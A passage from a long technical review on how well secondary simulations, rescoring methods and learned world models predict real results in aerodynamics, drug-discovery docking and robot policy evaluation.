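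A cold tunnel also corrects only the error caused by a mismatch in Reynolds number. The NASA facility stops at Mach 1.2, so it could not have revealed the Shuttle's problem even with a perfect match.

### When flow simulations agree

Designers now test many shapes in flow simulations before they build a tunnel model. To find out how reliable the simulations are, engineers hold public workshops where many teams simulate the same aircraft. Most of the programs run Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) simulations, which calculate only the average flow and use a *turbulence model*, a set of approximate equations, to represent the effect of the eddies. Other programs calculate the larger eddies directly, which takes more computation.

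The fifth High Lift Prediction Workshop, held in August 2024, covered *high lift*, the slow flight of take-off and landing. Its *Committee Summary* (2024) begins with a simple wing and fuselage at an angle of 11 degrees. The best RANS solutions that used the same turbulence model gave lift coefficients between 1.076 and 1.080, a range of less than half a percent. The range was five times as wide when the committee included other turbulence models and less carefully run simulations.

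Agreement between codes that use the same turbulence model shows only that the teams solved the same equations correctly. The committee had no tunnel data for this shape, so it could not tell which turbulence model was closest to reality.

The agreement also broke down on harder cases, such as an aircraft landing with slats extended from the front of the wing and flaps from the back. The committee measured scatter as 2√3 times the standard deviation, the full width of an evenly spread set of results. For the complete landing configuration near maximum lift, the scatter in the lift coefficient was 0.47 among RANS simulations and 0.19 for each of the two kinds of eddy-resolving simulation. The committee estimated that two wind tunnels should agree to within about 0.01. The scatter has not shrunk over the last three workshops.

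Every RANS solution submitted for the landing configuration also showed false wedges of separated flow behind the slat brackets at angles of attack beyond maximum lift. The wedges varied in size but appeared across different teams, codes and turbulence models. A designer who checked one RANS code against another would therefore have found the same kind of false separation in both. The eddy-resolving simulations gave more realistic patterns.

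The cause is still uncertain. Diskin and Park (2026), in *RANS Technical Focus Group (TFG)*, report that many of these calculations had not converged and that their results still changed when the teams refined the grid. One technique improved convergence, but the wedges remained on the grids tested. Modified turbulence models delayed the wedges, and some, but not all, simulations that let the flow vary over time removed them. At high angles, the RANS simulations mostly predicted less lift than was measured in the tunnel, and they predicted the pitching moment poorly. Explaining the false separation is the RANS group's main goal for the sixth workshop, due in June 2027.

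Simulations of cruising flight do better. The Drag Prediction Workshop's *AVIATION 2024 Touch Base* (2024) reports that in the seventh workshop, in 2022, the codes gave consistent results near cruise and up to the point where the aircraft begins to pitch up, but differed widely beyond it. However, the organisers had shifted the curves to match the tunnel data near cruise, which partly explains the agreement there. For the eighth workshop, in June 2026, they set up a group to look for the source of the scatter. *USM3D-ME Buffet Simulations of the ONERA OAT15A Airfoil for DPW-8/AePW-4* (Jamal, Pomeroy and Kelly, 2025), a contribution to that round, simulated *buffet*, an unsteady motion of the shock on a wing. The same program gave different solutions on two families of grids that the organisers had supplied.

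Comparing a simulation with a wind tunnel test is also difficult because the simulation often leaves out the tunnel's walls and supports. Knopp (2024), in *Errors and uncertainties in CFD validation for non-equilibrium turbulent boundary layer flows*, identifies such mismatches and the turbulence model as the two major sources of error in comparisons at high Reynolds number. If the simulation and the tunnel test both use the scale model's low Reynolds number, they may agree closely about the scale model but both be wrong about the aircraft.

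Simulations may be more useful for predicting how a result changes with scale than for predicting the result itself. In the 2024 high-lift workshop, teams simulated the same landing configuration at Reynolds numbers from about 1 million to 30 million. They disagreed widely about the lift, but at moderate angles most found that it rose with the Reynolds number and then levelled off, roughly as in preliminary tunnel data. The committee warns that better tunnel data could overturn this apparent agreement. An engineer could measure the lift in an ordinary tunnel and add the calculated change between tunnel and flight, assuming that the simulation's error is about the same at both Reynolds numbers. Wahls considered such calculations useful for attached flow but not dependable where the flow separates.

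## From docking scores to free-energy calculations and assays

In early drug discovery, a plan is a small molecule meant to bind to a particular protein, for example to block an enzyme that bacteria need. Suppliers now list billions of molecules they could make on request, far more than anyone could test. Chemists therefore give every molecule a quick computed score, apply slower calculations to the best ones, and order a few dozen or a few hundred for a laboratory test, or *assay*.

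### What each level calculates

*Docking*, the fastest level, starts from a known structure of the protein and usually keeps it rigid. The program tries the molecule in the binding site in many positions and shapes, estimates the forces between molecule and protein, and keeps the best arrangement, called the *pose*. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026) docked 1.6 billion molecules against CB2, a receptor that helps regulate immune responses, trying an average of 143,500 arrangements per molecule. The run took 128,444 processor hours, or about 0.3 seconds per molecule. More thorough runs take up to about 2 seconds per molecule.

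Docking is fast because it leaves out much of the physics of binding. A molecule has to shed the water around it before it can bind, and binding restricts its movement. *Ten quick tips to perform meaningful and reproducible molecular docking calculations* notes that docking scores often leave out this loss of movement, and that some programs also leave out the water.

The next level recalculates the energy of the docked pose with an *implicit-solvent* model, which treats the water as a continuous medium rather than as separate molecules. The review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* warns that the result is sensitive to the pose, the settings for the medium and the *force field* (the formulas for the forces between atoms).

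*Absolute binding free-energy perturbation* is more elaborate. It simulates the moving atoms of the protein, the molecule and the water, and gradually switches off the molecule's interactions with its surroundings, once in the binding site and once in plain water. Apart from a correction for concentration, the binding free energy is

ΔG = (free energy to switch off in water) − (free energy to switch off in the site).

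A negative ΔG means that the molecule prefers the site. It also gives the *dissociation constant*, the concentration of free molecule at which half the binding sites are occupied:

K_d = exp(ΔG / RT),

where K_d is in moles per litre and RT is about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature. A lower K_d means tighter binding, and every 1.4 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of ten. *Molecular docking and dynamics in protein serine/threonine kinase drug discovery* puts the computing cost of such refinements several orders of magnitude above that of docking.

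An assay tests a real sample of the molecule, for example by measuring how much a given concentration slows an enzyme. Someone has to make the molecule first, and the synthesis can fail. In Rachman and colleagues' two large searches, suppliers couldn't deliver 23 percent of the molecules ordered in one and 11 percent in the other.

### Larger libraries contain more artifacts

Larger libraries contain molecules with better docking scores. Researchers docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, then compared random subsets of different sizes. The scores of the best 5,000 molecules improved by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in library size.

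The single best score improved faster than that because the molecules at the very top were *artifacts*, the chemists' name for exploits of the scoring function, rather than unusually good fits to the receptors. For the dopamine D4 receptor, most were molecules bent into shapes that would take too much energy to hold. For the σ2 receptor, the program underestimated the energy needed to remove water from some molecules. For others, it used the wrong *tautomer*, a form of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place. After 1.3 billion molecules, more than 98 of the top 100 had the wrong tautomer. Beyond the top 100,000, artifacts almost disappeared.

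Chemists can test only a limited number of molecules, so rare artifacts become a bigger problem as the library grows. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact and artifacts outscore everything else, a large enough library will contain enough artifacts to take up every test.

| Library size | Artifacts in the library | Artifacts among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 10 |
| 10 million | 100 | 100 |
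| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100 |

The researchers also simulated a less extreme case. They drew the scores of ordinary molecules from a bell curve and those of artifacts from one of two distributions that favoured very good scores, then varied the library size and the share of artifacts. With either artifact distribution, the top of the list filled with artifacts as the library grew, much as heavy-tailed errors come to dominate a large pool of plans.

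Ordinary tests rarely reveal such artifacts in advance. A common control mixes known binders with *decoys*, similar molecules that are unlikely to bind, and checks that the binders score better. For one serotonin receptor, this control had 2,097 molecules. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact, a set that size has about a 2 percent chance of containing at least one.

One remedy is to choose molecules from further down the list. In a library of a billion, the best million scores may differ so little that the molecules are about equally likely to bind. The researchers' strategy takes 20 molecules from the top 100, 20 from the next 900, and so on through five ranges down to rank one million. The chemist doesn't need to know what kind of artifact to expect. In the table's example, artifacts would fill the first three ranges, so 60 of the 100 picks would be artifacts instead of all 100. In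 the simulations of large libraries, artifacts fell from 100 percent of the picks to between 25 and 50 percent.

Knowledge of the target can also help remove artifacts. In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) searched for inhibitors of AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin and related antibiotics. Nearly all its known inhibitors are negatively charged. In an earlier search, more than 96 percent of the 727 molecules in the top-scoring group were negatively charged, and most of the rest were artifacts. Restricting the search to negatively charged molecules therefore removes many artifacts, but it would also exclude any new kind of inhibitor that lacks this charge.

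### Catching artifacts with a second score

A molecule that scores well because of a gap in one scoring function may get an ordinary score from another. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tests this idea, and *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a post on the drug-discovery blog Practical Fragments, describes the results in detail.

The researchers started with an earlier search that had docked 1.71 billion molecules against AmpC and tested more than 1,400 of them. They rescored the tested molecules with FACTS, a fast implicit-solvent model, and plotted the new scores against the docking scores. Most of the inhibitors fell in a single cluster. Of the 268 molecules outside it, 262 had no effect even at 200 micromolar (µM). Roughly a fifth of all the tested molecules were active, if we count some slightly weaker ones, so a random 268 would have contained about 50 inhibitors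 instead of six.

They then applied FACTS to nine other targets, rescoring the top 165,000 to 500,000 molecules for each. Between 7 and 19 percent of the docking hits were outliers. For six targets, none of the outliers was a strong binder, but for each of the other three, the filter would have discarded one potent molecule.

The better evidence comes from 128 high-scoring molecules that nobody had yet tested on AmpC. The researchers sorted them into likely artifacts and plausible inhibitors before the assay.

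| | Predicted artifacts | Plausible molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 39 | 89 |
| Active at 200 µM | 0 | 51 (57%) |
| Inhibition constant below 50 µM | 0 | 19 |

None of the 39 predicted artifacts was an inhibitor, so the true rate of inhibitors among such molecules is probably below about 7 percent. Leaving out the predicted artifacts would have raised the hit rate, the share of tested molecules that are active, from 40 to 57 percent. The researchers deliberately included many of them, so the gain would usually be smaller. If 19 percent of a shortlist are artifacts, removing them raises the hit rate by about a quarter, for example from 20 to 25 percent.

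More computation did not always produce a better filter. GBMV, an implicit-solvent model that takes more computation than FACTS, identified at most 24 artifacts and wrongly flagged nine real inhibitors. Free-energy perturbation identified 37 artifacts and flagged none of the confirmed inhibitors.

This filter works because an artifact's very large error is specific to docking (A), so the second method doesn't repeat it. The filter can't identify every inactive molecule, and 38 of the 89 plausible molecules still failed.

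### Telling binders from near misses

In *On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens*, Sindt, Bret and Rognan (2025) applied eight rescoring methods to ten lists of molecules that chemists had chosen from very large docking searches and tested. The methods included simple scoring formulas, machine learning, molecular mechanics and quantum mechanics. The most sophisticated methods usually predicted best, but none reliably separated binders from inactive molecules in all ten lists. Adjusting the atoms to lower the energy before rescoring helped the physics-based methods only slightly and made the scoring formulas and machine-learning methods worse.

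These results are compatible with the success on AmpC because an artifact's score is far off, while a binder and a near miss may differ very little. A molecule with a K_d of 10 µM binds only 2.2 kcal/mol more strongly than one with a K_d of 400 µM. An error of 2 kcal/mol could reverse the order of those two molecules, but it would hardly matter for identifying an artifact.

Free-energy calculations have sometimes picked out the active molecules from those that docking had already selected. In *Shape-Based Virtual Screening of a Billion-Compound Library Identifies Mycobacterial Lipoamide Dehydrogenase Inhibitors*, Michino, Beautrait and colleagues (2023) looked for molecules that block an enzyme of the tuberculosis bacterium. They searched 1.12 billion molecules for shapes like those of 27 known inhibitors, used docking to remove those that did not fit, and tested 88. Six blocked the enzyme.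 They then ran free-energy calculations on all 88, which ranked all six hits in the top 12, compared with the top 33 by docking score.

A random ranking would put all six in the top 12 less than twice in a million tries. But the six successes are not independent, because all six resemble the known inhibitors and a calculation that favoured that chemical family would have ranked them all highly. Michino and colleagues also knew the assay results beforehand, and several of them worked for Schrödinger, which makes the software.

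The calculated energies were much less accurate than the ranking. The best-scoring hit had a calculated ΔG of about −12 to −13 kcal/mol, which corresponds to a K_d of around 1 nanomolar or less. In the assay, it took about 5 µM of the compound to halve the enzyme's activity, several thousand times as much. K_d and the half-inhibiting concentration are different measures, but they nearly agreed for a close relative of this molecule. A calculation can rank molecules well if it overstates their binding by similar amounts, but a chemist can't use its result to predict the assay's.

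### How many molecules to test

A few dozen assays give only a rough idea of how well a search has worked. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports assay results for 1,521 molecules from the search of 1.7 billion against AmpC. When the researchers drew smaller samples from these results, the hit rate stabilized only after several hundred tests.

This is about what we would expect from chance. If a fraction p of all candidates are active, the hit rate in n tests has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The table uses p = 0.25.

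| Molecules tested | Range that contains the measured hit rate 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 44 | 12–38% |
| 100 | 17–33% |
| 400 | 21–29% |
| 1,500 | 23–27% |

Sample size matters when chemists compare two searches. Researchers tested only 44 molecules from an earlier search of 99 million, and the hit rate in the larger search was twice as high. If the larger search's rate was about 25 percent, as Mailhot and colleagues report, the smaller one had about five hits. With five hits in 44 tests, its true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 percent, so the improvement could be sixfold or almost nothing. (Mailhot and colleagues give the smaller search's hit rate as 2 percent, which does not fit a doubling.) The larger search also found 50 times as many inhibitors, mostly because the researchers tested about 35 times as many molecules.

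Mailhot and colleagues made a more even comparison using a library of 13.2 billion molecules. They docked the 360 million that were negatively charged and tested 241 of the best. They also developed a method of docking a small sample, searching for molecules similar to the best of them, docking those and repeating. This method found 80 percent of the top-scoring molecules after docking about 0.15 percent of the library. It had found 187 of the 241 tested molecules, and 27 of those 187 were inhibitors with an inhibition constant below 13 µM, compared with 11 of the 187 top-scoring molecules from the search of 1.7 billion.

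Larger libraries therefore seem to contain both better molecules and more artifacts. But this laboratory knows AmpC unusually well, and the researchers chose molecules from the top one in 250,000. In their experience, artifacts start to appear only beyond the top one in a million.

### Learned predictors as a second stage

Boltz-2 is a neural network that predicts binding pose and strength from the protein's sequence and the molecule's formula. According to *ToolMol* (2026), it needs nearly 1,000 times less computation than a free-energy calculation. It is still about 10,000 times slower than docking, so chemists can use it on a shortlist but not on a library of billions.

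*ToolMol* compares the two methods that need less computation, Boltz-2 and docking, with free-energy calculations for 32 molecules and c-MET, a protein involved in some cancers. Boltz-2 explained 42 percent of the variation in the calculated energies, and docking explained 9 percent. This shows only how well Boltz-2 reproduces another model.

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods with assays by rescoring 2,340 molecules that chemists had selected by docking and then tested. The table shows how often each method gave a randomly chosen binder a better score than a randomly chosen non-binder, where guessing would give 50 percent. AlphaFold3 is another network that predicts poses, and its score is its confidence in the pose.

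| Target | Docking | Boltz-2 | AlphaFold3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 79% | 84% | 56% |
| AmpC | 77% | 68% | 61% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 71% | 71% | 46% |

Boltz-2 was better than docking on one target, worse on another and equal on the third. Kim and colleagues caution that docking had an advantage because it had selected the molecules. The selection could also have hurt docking, since many of the non-binders were on the list only because docking had scored them too favorably. The two methods' scores were only weakly correlated, so combining them might work better than using either one alone.

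Boltz-2's accuracy seems to depend partly on its training data. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* reports that Boltz-2's success varied more between AmpC and another enzyme than the other methods' success did, and tended to be higher where similarity to the training data was greater. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Affinity Prediction Methods on Novel Lead Optimization Data*, Boltz-2 ranked one group of related molecules about as well as free-energy calculations did. But all its predictions fell within a fivefold range of potency, apparently because similar molecules in the training data had potencies in that range. Such a predictor can give sensible values for typical molecules but miss the exceptional one that a search is meant to find.

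Shared training data can also make two predictors agree. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) compares Boltz-2 with a model that takes only the small molecule as input, not the protein. Of the four targets tested, the two models agreed well only on the one whose molecules had close relatives in the public database of protein structures. The researchers suggest that both models had learned similar information about that group.

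A limited set of assay results for the target can improve a learned predictor. *Adapting Boltz-2 with limited experimental activity data improves early enrichment* (2026) describes retraining only the parts of Boltz-2 that predict binding, so that more binders appear near the top of the list. The poses stay the same, so any errors in them remain. For TRPM8, a protein that senses cold, *TRPM8 virtual screening* reports that general-purpose learned scores were at most modestly better than docking, and argues for training models on data for the target itself, including many inactive molecules.

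### Errors that the calculations share

Each calculation usually starts from the results of the one before. Michino and colleagues docked their molecules into one crystal structure of the enzyme, then started the free-energy calculations from the docked poses. If a molecule binds somewhere else, the simulation may be too short for it to get there. The team did check one doubtful pose. A crystal structure of a close relative of their best hit showed one end flipped over, so they repeated the calculation with that end flipped, and the result hardly changed.

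Rachman and colleagues found larger discrepancies when they measured the structures of two molecules bound to CB2. Both were close to their docked positions, but some of the predicted hydrogen bonds, weak attractions that help hold a molecule in place, were missing. One molecule had also bound as the mirror image of the predicted form. An implicit-solvent model that rescored the docked poses would also have counted the bonds that were missing from the measured structures.

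The wrong tautomer can also carry over from docking to a free-energy calculation, which normally keeps the tautomer it starts with. Suppose converting a molecule from its normal form in water to the form used in docking takes 4 kcal/mol. Even a perfect free-energy calculation for the docked form would then overestimate the molecule's binding affinity by a factor of about 850, unless the chemist added the 4 kcal/mol to the result.

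Errors in the protein's structure may more often make a search miss good molecules. Kim and colleagues compared predictions with crystal structures of hundreds of molecules bound to Mac1, a coronavirus protein. In 20 of these structures, a protein loop had moved about 0.8 nanometres. Docking could not show this movement because it kept the protein rigid, and AlphaFold3 did not predict it in any of the 20. A molecule that fits only after the loop moves could get a poor docking score and never be checked with a more accurate calculation.

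Force fields are another source of shared error, because many programs approximate the same forces in similar ways. *Molecular docking and dynamics in protein serine/threonine kinase drug discovery* names metal atoms and complicated arrangements of water as cases where even free-energy calculations depend heavily on the force field.

On Mac1, AlphaFold3's pose errors correlated at 0.72 with those of Chai-1, another learned predictor, but only at 0.45 with those of docking, which works quite differently. A correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero, so some molecules were hard for both kinds of method.

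### Errors in the assay

An assay doesn't depend on a force field or a computed pose, but it can still be wrong. Feng, Simeonov and colleagues (2007) describe a common problem in which some molecules clump together into tiny particles that inhibit many enzymes without fitting any particular binding site. Other molecules react chemically with the protein or interfere with the light signal that the assay measures.

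Chemists can test for clumping by adding detergent, which breaks up the clumps. If the inhibition disappears, the clumps probably caused it. They can also look for clumps with light scattering, or test whether the molecule inhibits an unrelated enzyme. In Rachman and colleagues' first search, eight of 34 molecules seemed to bind to CB2, but two of these formed clumps and inhibited an unrelated enzyme unless detergent was present. In the AmpC test of 128 molecules, one of the ten most potent inhibitors formed clumps. Mailhot and colleagues ran all their assays with detergent and found no clumps in the ten potent inhibitors they checked.

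The share of false hits depends on how well the earlier stages select real binders. In Rachman and colleagues' first search, about 6 percent of the molecules clumped and 18 percent were real binders, so a quarter of the apparent hits were false. If only 0.5 percent had been real binders, the same rate of clumping would have made more than 90 percent of the hits false. The risk also rises with the concentration tested, so it is greatest for the weak binders that a first search often finds.

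Even a correct measurement of binding may not show what a molecule does in a cell. Michino and colleagues improved one of their hits until it bound the tuberculosis enzyme at about 0.24 µM, but it did not stop the bacteria growing. They noted that it detached from the enzyme quickly, whereas slow detachment had helped related molecules work in bacteria. Rachman and colleagues docked 2.6 billion molecules against the inactive form of the CB2 receptor, hoping to find molecules that would reduce the receptor's activity. Of the ten they studied most closely, three reduced it and five increased it, including the most potent one.

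## Whether a second simulator predicts how robots and vehicles behave

Several groups have run enough robot trials to measure how well a simulator predicts what a robot will do. These trials take longer than chemical assays, which chemists can run on hundreds of molecules to count how often their calculations were right.

### Training in one physics engine and testing in another

A *physics engine* is the part of a simulator that calculates how bodies move and what happens when they touch. Many researchers train a robot's policy in a fast engine, then run it unchanged in a second one before putting it on the robot. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) describes the usual order for a humanoid robot, which is to train in an engine called Isaac Gym, test in another, MuJoCo, and then move to the robot.

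*Humanoid-Gym* (Gu, Wang and Chen, 2024) provides tools for testing robot control policies in a second simulator before trying them on real robots. The policies are trained in Isaac Gym, which runs 8,192 simulated robots at once on graphics processors, and then tested in MuJoCo, which is slower but more accurate. The researchers calibrated MuJoCo by having a real robot and a simulated one swing their legs in the same pattern until the joint angles nearly matched. The policies controlled walking on flat and uneven ground in MuJoCo, and then on two real robots.

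These results don't show how well MuJoCo predicts success. Gu and colleagues compared joint movements rather than success rates. Researchers also don't normally test a policy on the robot if it falls over in MuJoCo, so they don't learn whether it would have walked.

A second engine mainly tests three things:

- **Contact.** Engines use different approximations for the forces between touching bodies, so a gait that exploits one engine's approximation will often fail in another.
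- **Timing.** The second engine may use different time steps or add delays. On the robot in *From Language to Locomotion*, commands took 18 to 30 milliseconds to arrive.
- **Software.** In *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), the second simulator and the real robot run the same observation and control code, so the simulation can expose bugs in it.

However, the second engine usually copies the first engine's task, motor model and description of the robot, including its masses and dimensions, so both engines share any errors in these. Comparing the second engine with the hardware can reveal such errors. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes this comparison for a MuJoCo model that also uses the real robot's controller settings.

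*UniLab* (2026) reports moving policies between two engines in both directions, with 100 runs for each combination. Policies for walking, dancing and a wall flip succeeded every time in both engines, and only those for a shuttle run did noticeably worse after the move. Either the other policies were sound or they exploited errors that both engines share, and only tests on a real robot could show which.

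### A wheeled robot with a separate policy for each stage

The wheeled robot of Neary and colleagues had to drive around a building and reach its goal at least 95 percent of the time. They divided the journey into short stages called *subtasks*. A subtask begins within 3 metres of a start point and 29 degrees of a set heading. It ends within 1 metre of the next point and 23 degrees of the next heading. The pipeline works as follows:

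1. A learning program trains a separate policy for each subtask in the low-fidelity simulator.
2. Each policy runs 100 times there, from random positions within its starting conditions, to estimate its success rate.
3. A planning program chooses a route and calculates the success rate that each of its subtasks needs.
4. Policies that fall short get more training. If one still falls short, the program looks for another route.
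5. The policies run in the high-fidelity simulator and then on the robot.

The chance of completing a route is at least the product of its subtasks' success rates, provided that each policy achieves its rate from every permitted starting position. The first route had six subtasks, with estimated rates of 1.00, 0.98, 1.00, 1.00, 0.90 and 0.97, which gives a product of 0.86. More training raised the fifth rate to 1.00 and the product to 0.951, just enough to meet the route's requirement. The paper gives the fifth subtask's target as 0.95, but that rate would have raised the product to only 0.90. A policy with no failures in 100 runs could still fail up to 3 percent of the time, so the true product may fall short of the requirement. The calculation applies only to the simulator in which the researchers measured the rates.

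On this first route, the robot's paths in the high-fidelity simulator and in the real world were almost identical. But after the barricade forced it onto its second route, the real robot failed to make a turn, probably because of loose gravel, and the same simulator had not predicted the failure. Good predictions on one route were therefore weak evidence about another. Because the task was divided into subtasks, Neary and colleagues could fix the problem by making the turn less sharp and retraining three policies instead of the whole system.

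### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested a simulator's predictions more systematically. They trained nine policies, with different sensors and training settings, to drive a small robot to a given point. They then scanned a room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and built a copy of it in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. Each policy made 45 trips in the real room and 45 in the copy. The real trips took about 40 hours in total, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

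With the settings of a 2019 public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely.

One cause was that simulated robots in Habitat slid along walls when they hit them, instead of stopping. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so a robot that slid around a corner was scored as if it had taken a shorter path through the wall. The policies learned to exploit this. On the real robot, a bump sensor stops the motors on contact, so the same policies failed badly.

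Kadian and colleagues tried Habitat with and without sliding, and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best predictions came with sliding off and no random error:

| | Competition settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for a score that also rewards short paths | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order (of 36) | 9 | 5 |

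Leaving out the random errors improved the predictions, even though those errors came from measurements of how such robots really move, so a more detailed simulator does not always predict better.

The new correlations are probably somewhat too high because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies on which they report the result (the optimizer's curse). Even without that selection, a correlation of 0.844 across nine policies is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.97.

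A second simulator might not have caught the sliding, because two other navigation simulators allowed it by default and it was common in several more. If both simulators allowed sliding, only the real robot could have revealed the error. Some later work, such as *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), turned sliding off to prevent the short cuts.

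A simulator can also predict some aspects of driving much better than others. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) compares combinations of route planners and steering controllers on a car-like robot and in a matching simulation. For a given planner, the simulation correctly ranked the controllers by their largest departure from the path. Across all combinations, the rank correlation was 0.60 for the time taken, 0.03 for the final distance from the goal and −0.71 for path efficiency. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six combinations, in which case a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.71 would occur by chance about one time in seven. Still, an engineer who checked only the departures from the path would have overestimated how well the simulation predicted the other measures.

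### Robot swarms in an altered simulator

A second simulator can be useful without being more realistic than the first. In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) collected 1,021 control programs that earlier studies had tested on swarms of small two-wheeled robots. The programs came from 18 design methods and covered 45 missions, such as gathering in one place or carrying items to a nest.

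They ran every program in the simulator used for the original designs and in an altered version, which they call a *pseudo-reality*. The two versions differ only in their random noise. In the altered one, wheel noise is three times as large, light-sensor noise is 18 times as large, and robots fail to locate their neighbours slightly more often. Ligot and Birattari had found these values earlier by trial and error, while trying to reproduce in simulation a known case in which two design methods swapped rank on real robots.

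They measured the error of each prediction as

((predicted performance − real performance) / real performance)².

An error of 1 means that the prediction was wrong by as much as the real performance itself.

| Control programs | Median error, original simulator | Median error, altered simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Evolved neural networks | almost 26 | 1.0 |
| Programs assembled from ready-made behaviours | 0.10 | 0.09 |
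| Programs designed by people | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the neural networks. An error of 26 means the original simulator typically predicted about six times their real performance.

The altered simulator was much less useful for choosing between two programs. It picked the better one in 54 percent of 43,520 pairs, compared with 47 percent for the original simulator and 50 percent expected by chance. When the two programs came from different families, such as a neural network and a human design, it was right 67 percent of the time and the original 51 percent. Within a family, both simulators were right less than half the time. The altered simulator could therefore identify a family of programs that transfers badly, but not the best program within a family.

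Ligot and Birattari also designed programs in the altered simulator to test whether it was simply more realistic. These programs did no better on real robots. Neural networks evolved in the original simulator lost 81 percent of their simulated performance, and those evolved in the altered one lost 86 percent. So the altered simulator predicted better because the search had not exploited it, and it would lose that advantage if designers searched in it too. The two versions differ only in noise, so comparing them would not reveal errors in the physics they share.

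### Learned video models as simulators

Researchers can also train a video model, called a *world model*, to predict what a robot's cameras would see after each action. The policy uses the generated images to choose its next action, and the cycle repeats. A person or another model judges whether the video shows success. With a world model, researchers don't have to build every object and scene by hand, but it simulates physics only as accurately as it has learned to.

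*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, mentioned in the first section, used a video model that ranked eight policies accurately but underrated them. The researchers tested the policies on 80 combinations of scene and instruction for a two-armed robot, then changed the scenes by adding toys, changing the background or replacing the object to pick up. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86. This correlation measures how well the model predicts which changes make the task harder, not how well it compares policies.

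Other models instead overestimate how well policies perform. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both models it tested tended to make tasks easier than they were in reality, but it compared only three policies, with five real runs of each per task. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports slightly inflated scores, though they correlated strongly with real-world scores on all four tasks.

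The most worrying error is overrating policies that fail. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) trained a video model partly on runs of the OpenVLA policy in LIBERO, a conventional simulator. They then used LIBERO in place of reality. They tested OpenVLA unaltered and with random noise added to its actions, which ruined its performance. The first row of the table averages their results over four groups of tasks.

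| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Low noise | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Medium noise | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| High noise | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The video model's scores were too low for the familiar, unaltered policy and far too high for the noisy versions. Quevedo and colleagues point out that the scores still ranked the three noisy versions correctly. But the low-noise version scored higher than the unaltered policy, which succeeded about seven times as often. The standard error on the score of 0.50 was 0.15, so that reversal could be due to chance. Even so, an engineer relying on these scores would have had no reason to prefer the unaltered policy.

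The researchers think the model is more likely to generate a false success when the actions are unfamiliar. The language model that judged the videos seems a less likely cause, because it rarely labeled failures as successes in LIBERO's own videos. However, that test did not cover generated videos, which may contain stranger failures.

Newer models' predictions correlate better with real robots' success. *Physical AI* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.78 for WorldGym, a later version of the same project. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88 across a wide range of policies and shows how false successes in a model's output can cause large errors in the predicted success rate. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a model that also learns how attempts fail reached 0.983 for six policies, with 90 sessions each. In that test, though, the model received each policy's sequence of actions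 and predicted the outcome, so the policies could not react to the generated images or to flaws in them.

A video model generates frames by removing noise in several passes, and using fewer passes to reduce computation can change how policies rank. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that with only two passes, some models ranked two well-known policies in the reverse order of their real results.

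### Rankings, success rates and rare failures

An engineer choosing between two policies needs a simulator that ranks them correctly. Deciding whether a policy is ready to use requires knowing its actual success rate, and assessing the risk of injury requires knowing about failures that may happen once in thousands of runs. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists ranking, predicted success and risk as separate things a world model should preserve, but its key measure is a correlation between success rates.

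Many of these studies also report the *mean maximum rank violation*, which directly measures errors in the simulator's ranking of policies. Each policy is compared with every other policy that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, and its violation is the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs. The metric is the average violation over all policies. Suppose three policies succeed 80, 70 and 30 percent of the time in the real world, and the simulator swaps the top two. The violations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the average is 0.067.

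A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still give the wrong success rates. *DREAM* (2026) reports a reconstructed simulation that ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. In all but one case, its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 on general tasks, but only 0.74 once three precision tasks are included, because the policy often failed at these in simulation. A policy can also behave differently in simulation even when its success rate is similar. On one task, the policy succeeded 100 percent of the time in reality and 80 percent in simulation, but moved its gripper differently.

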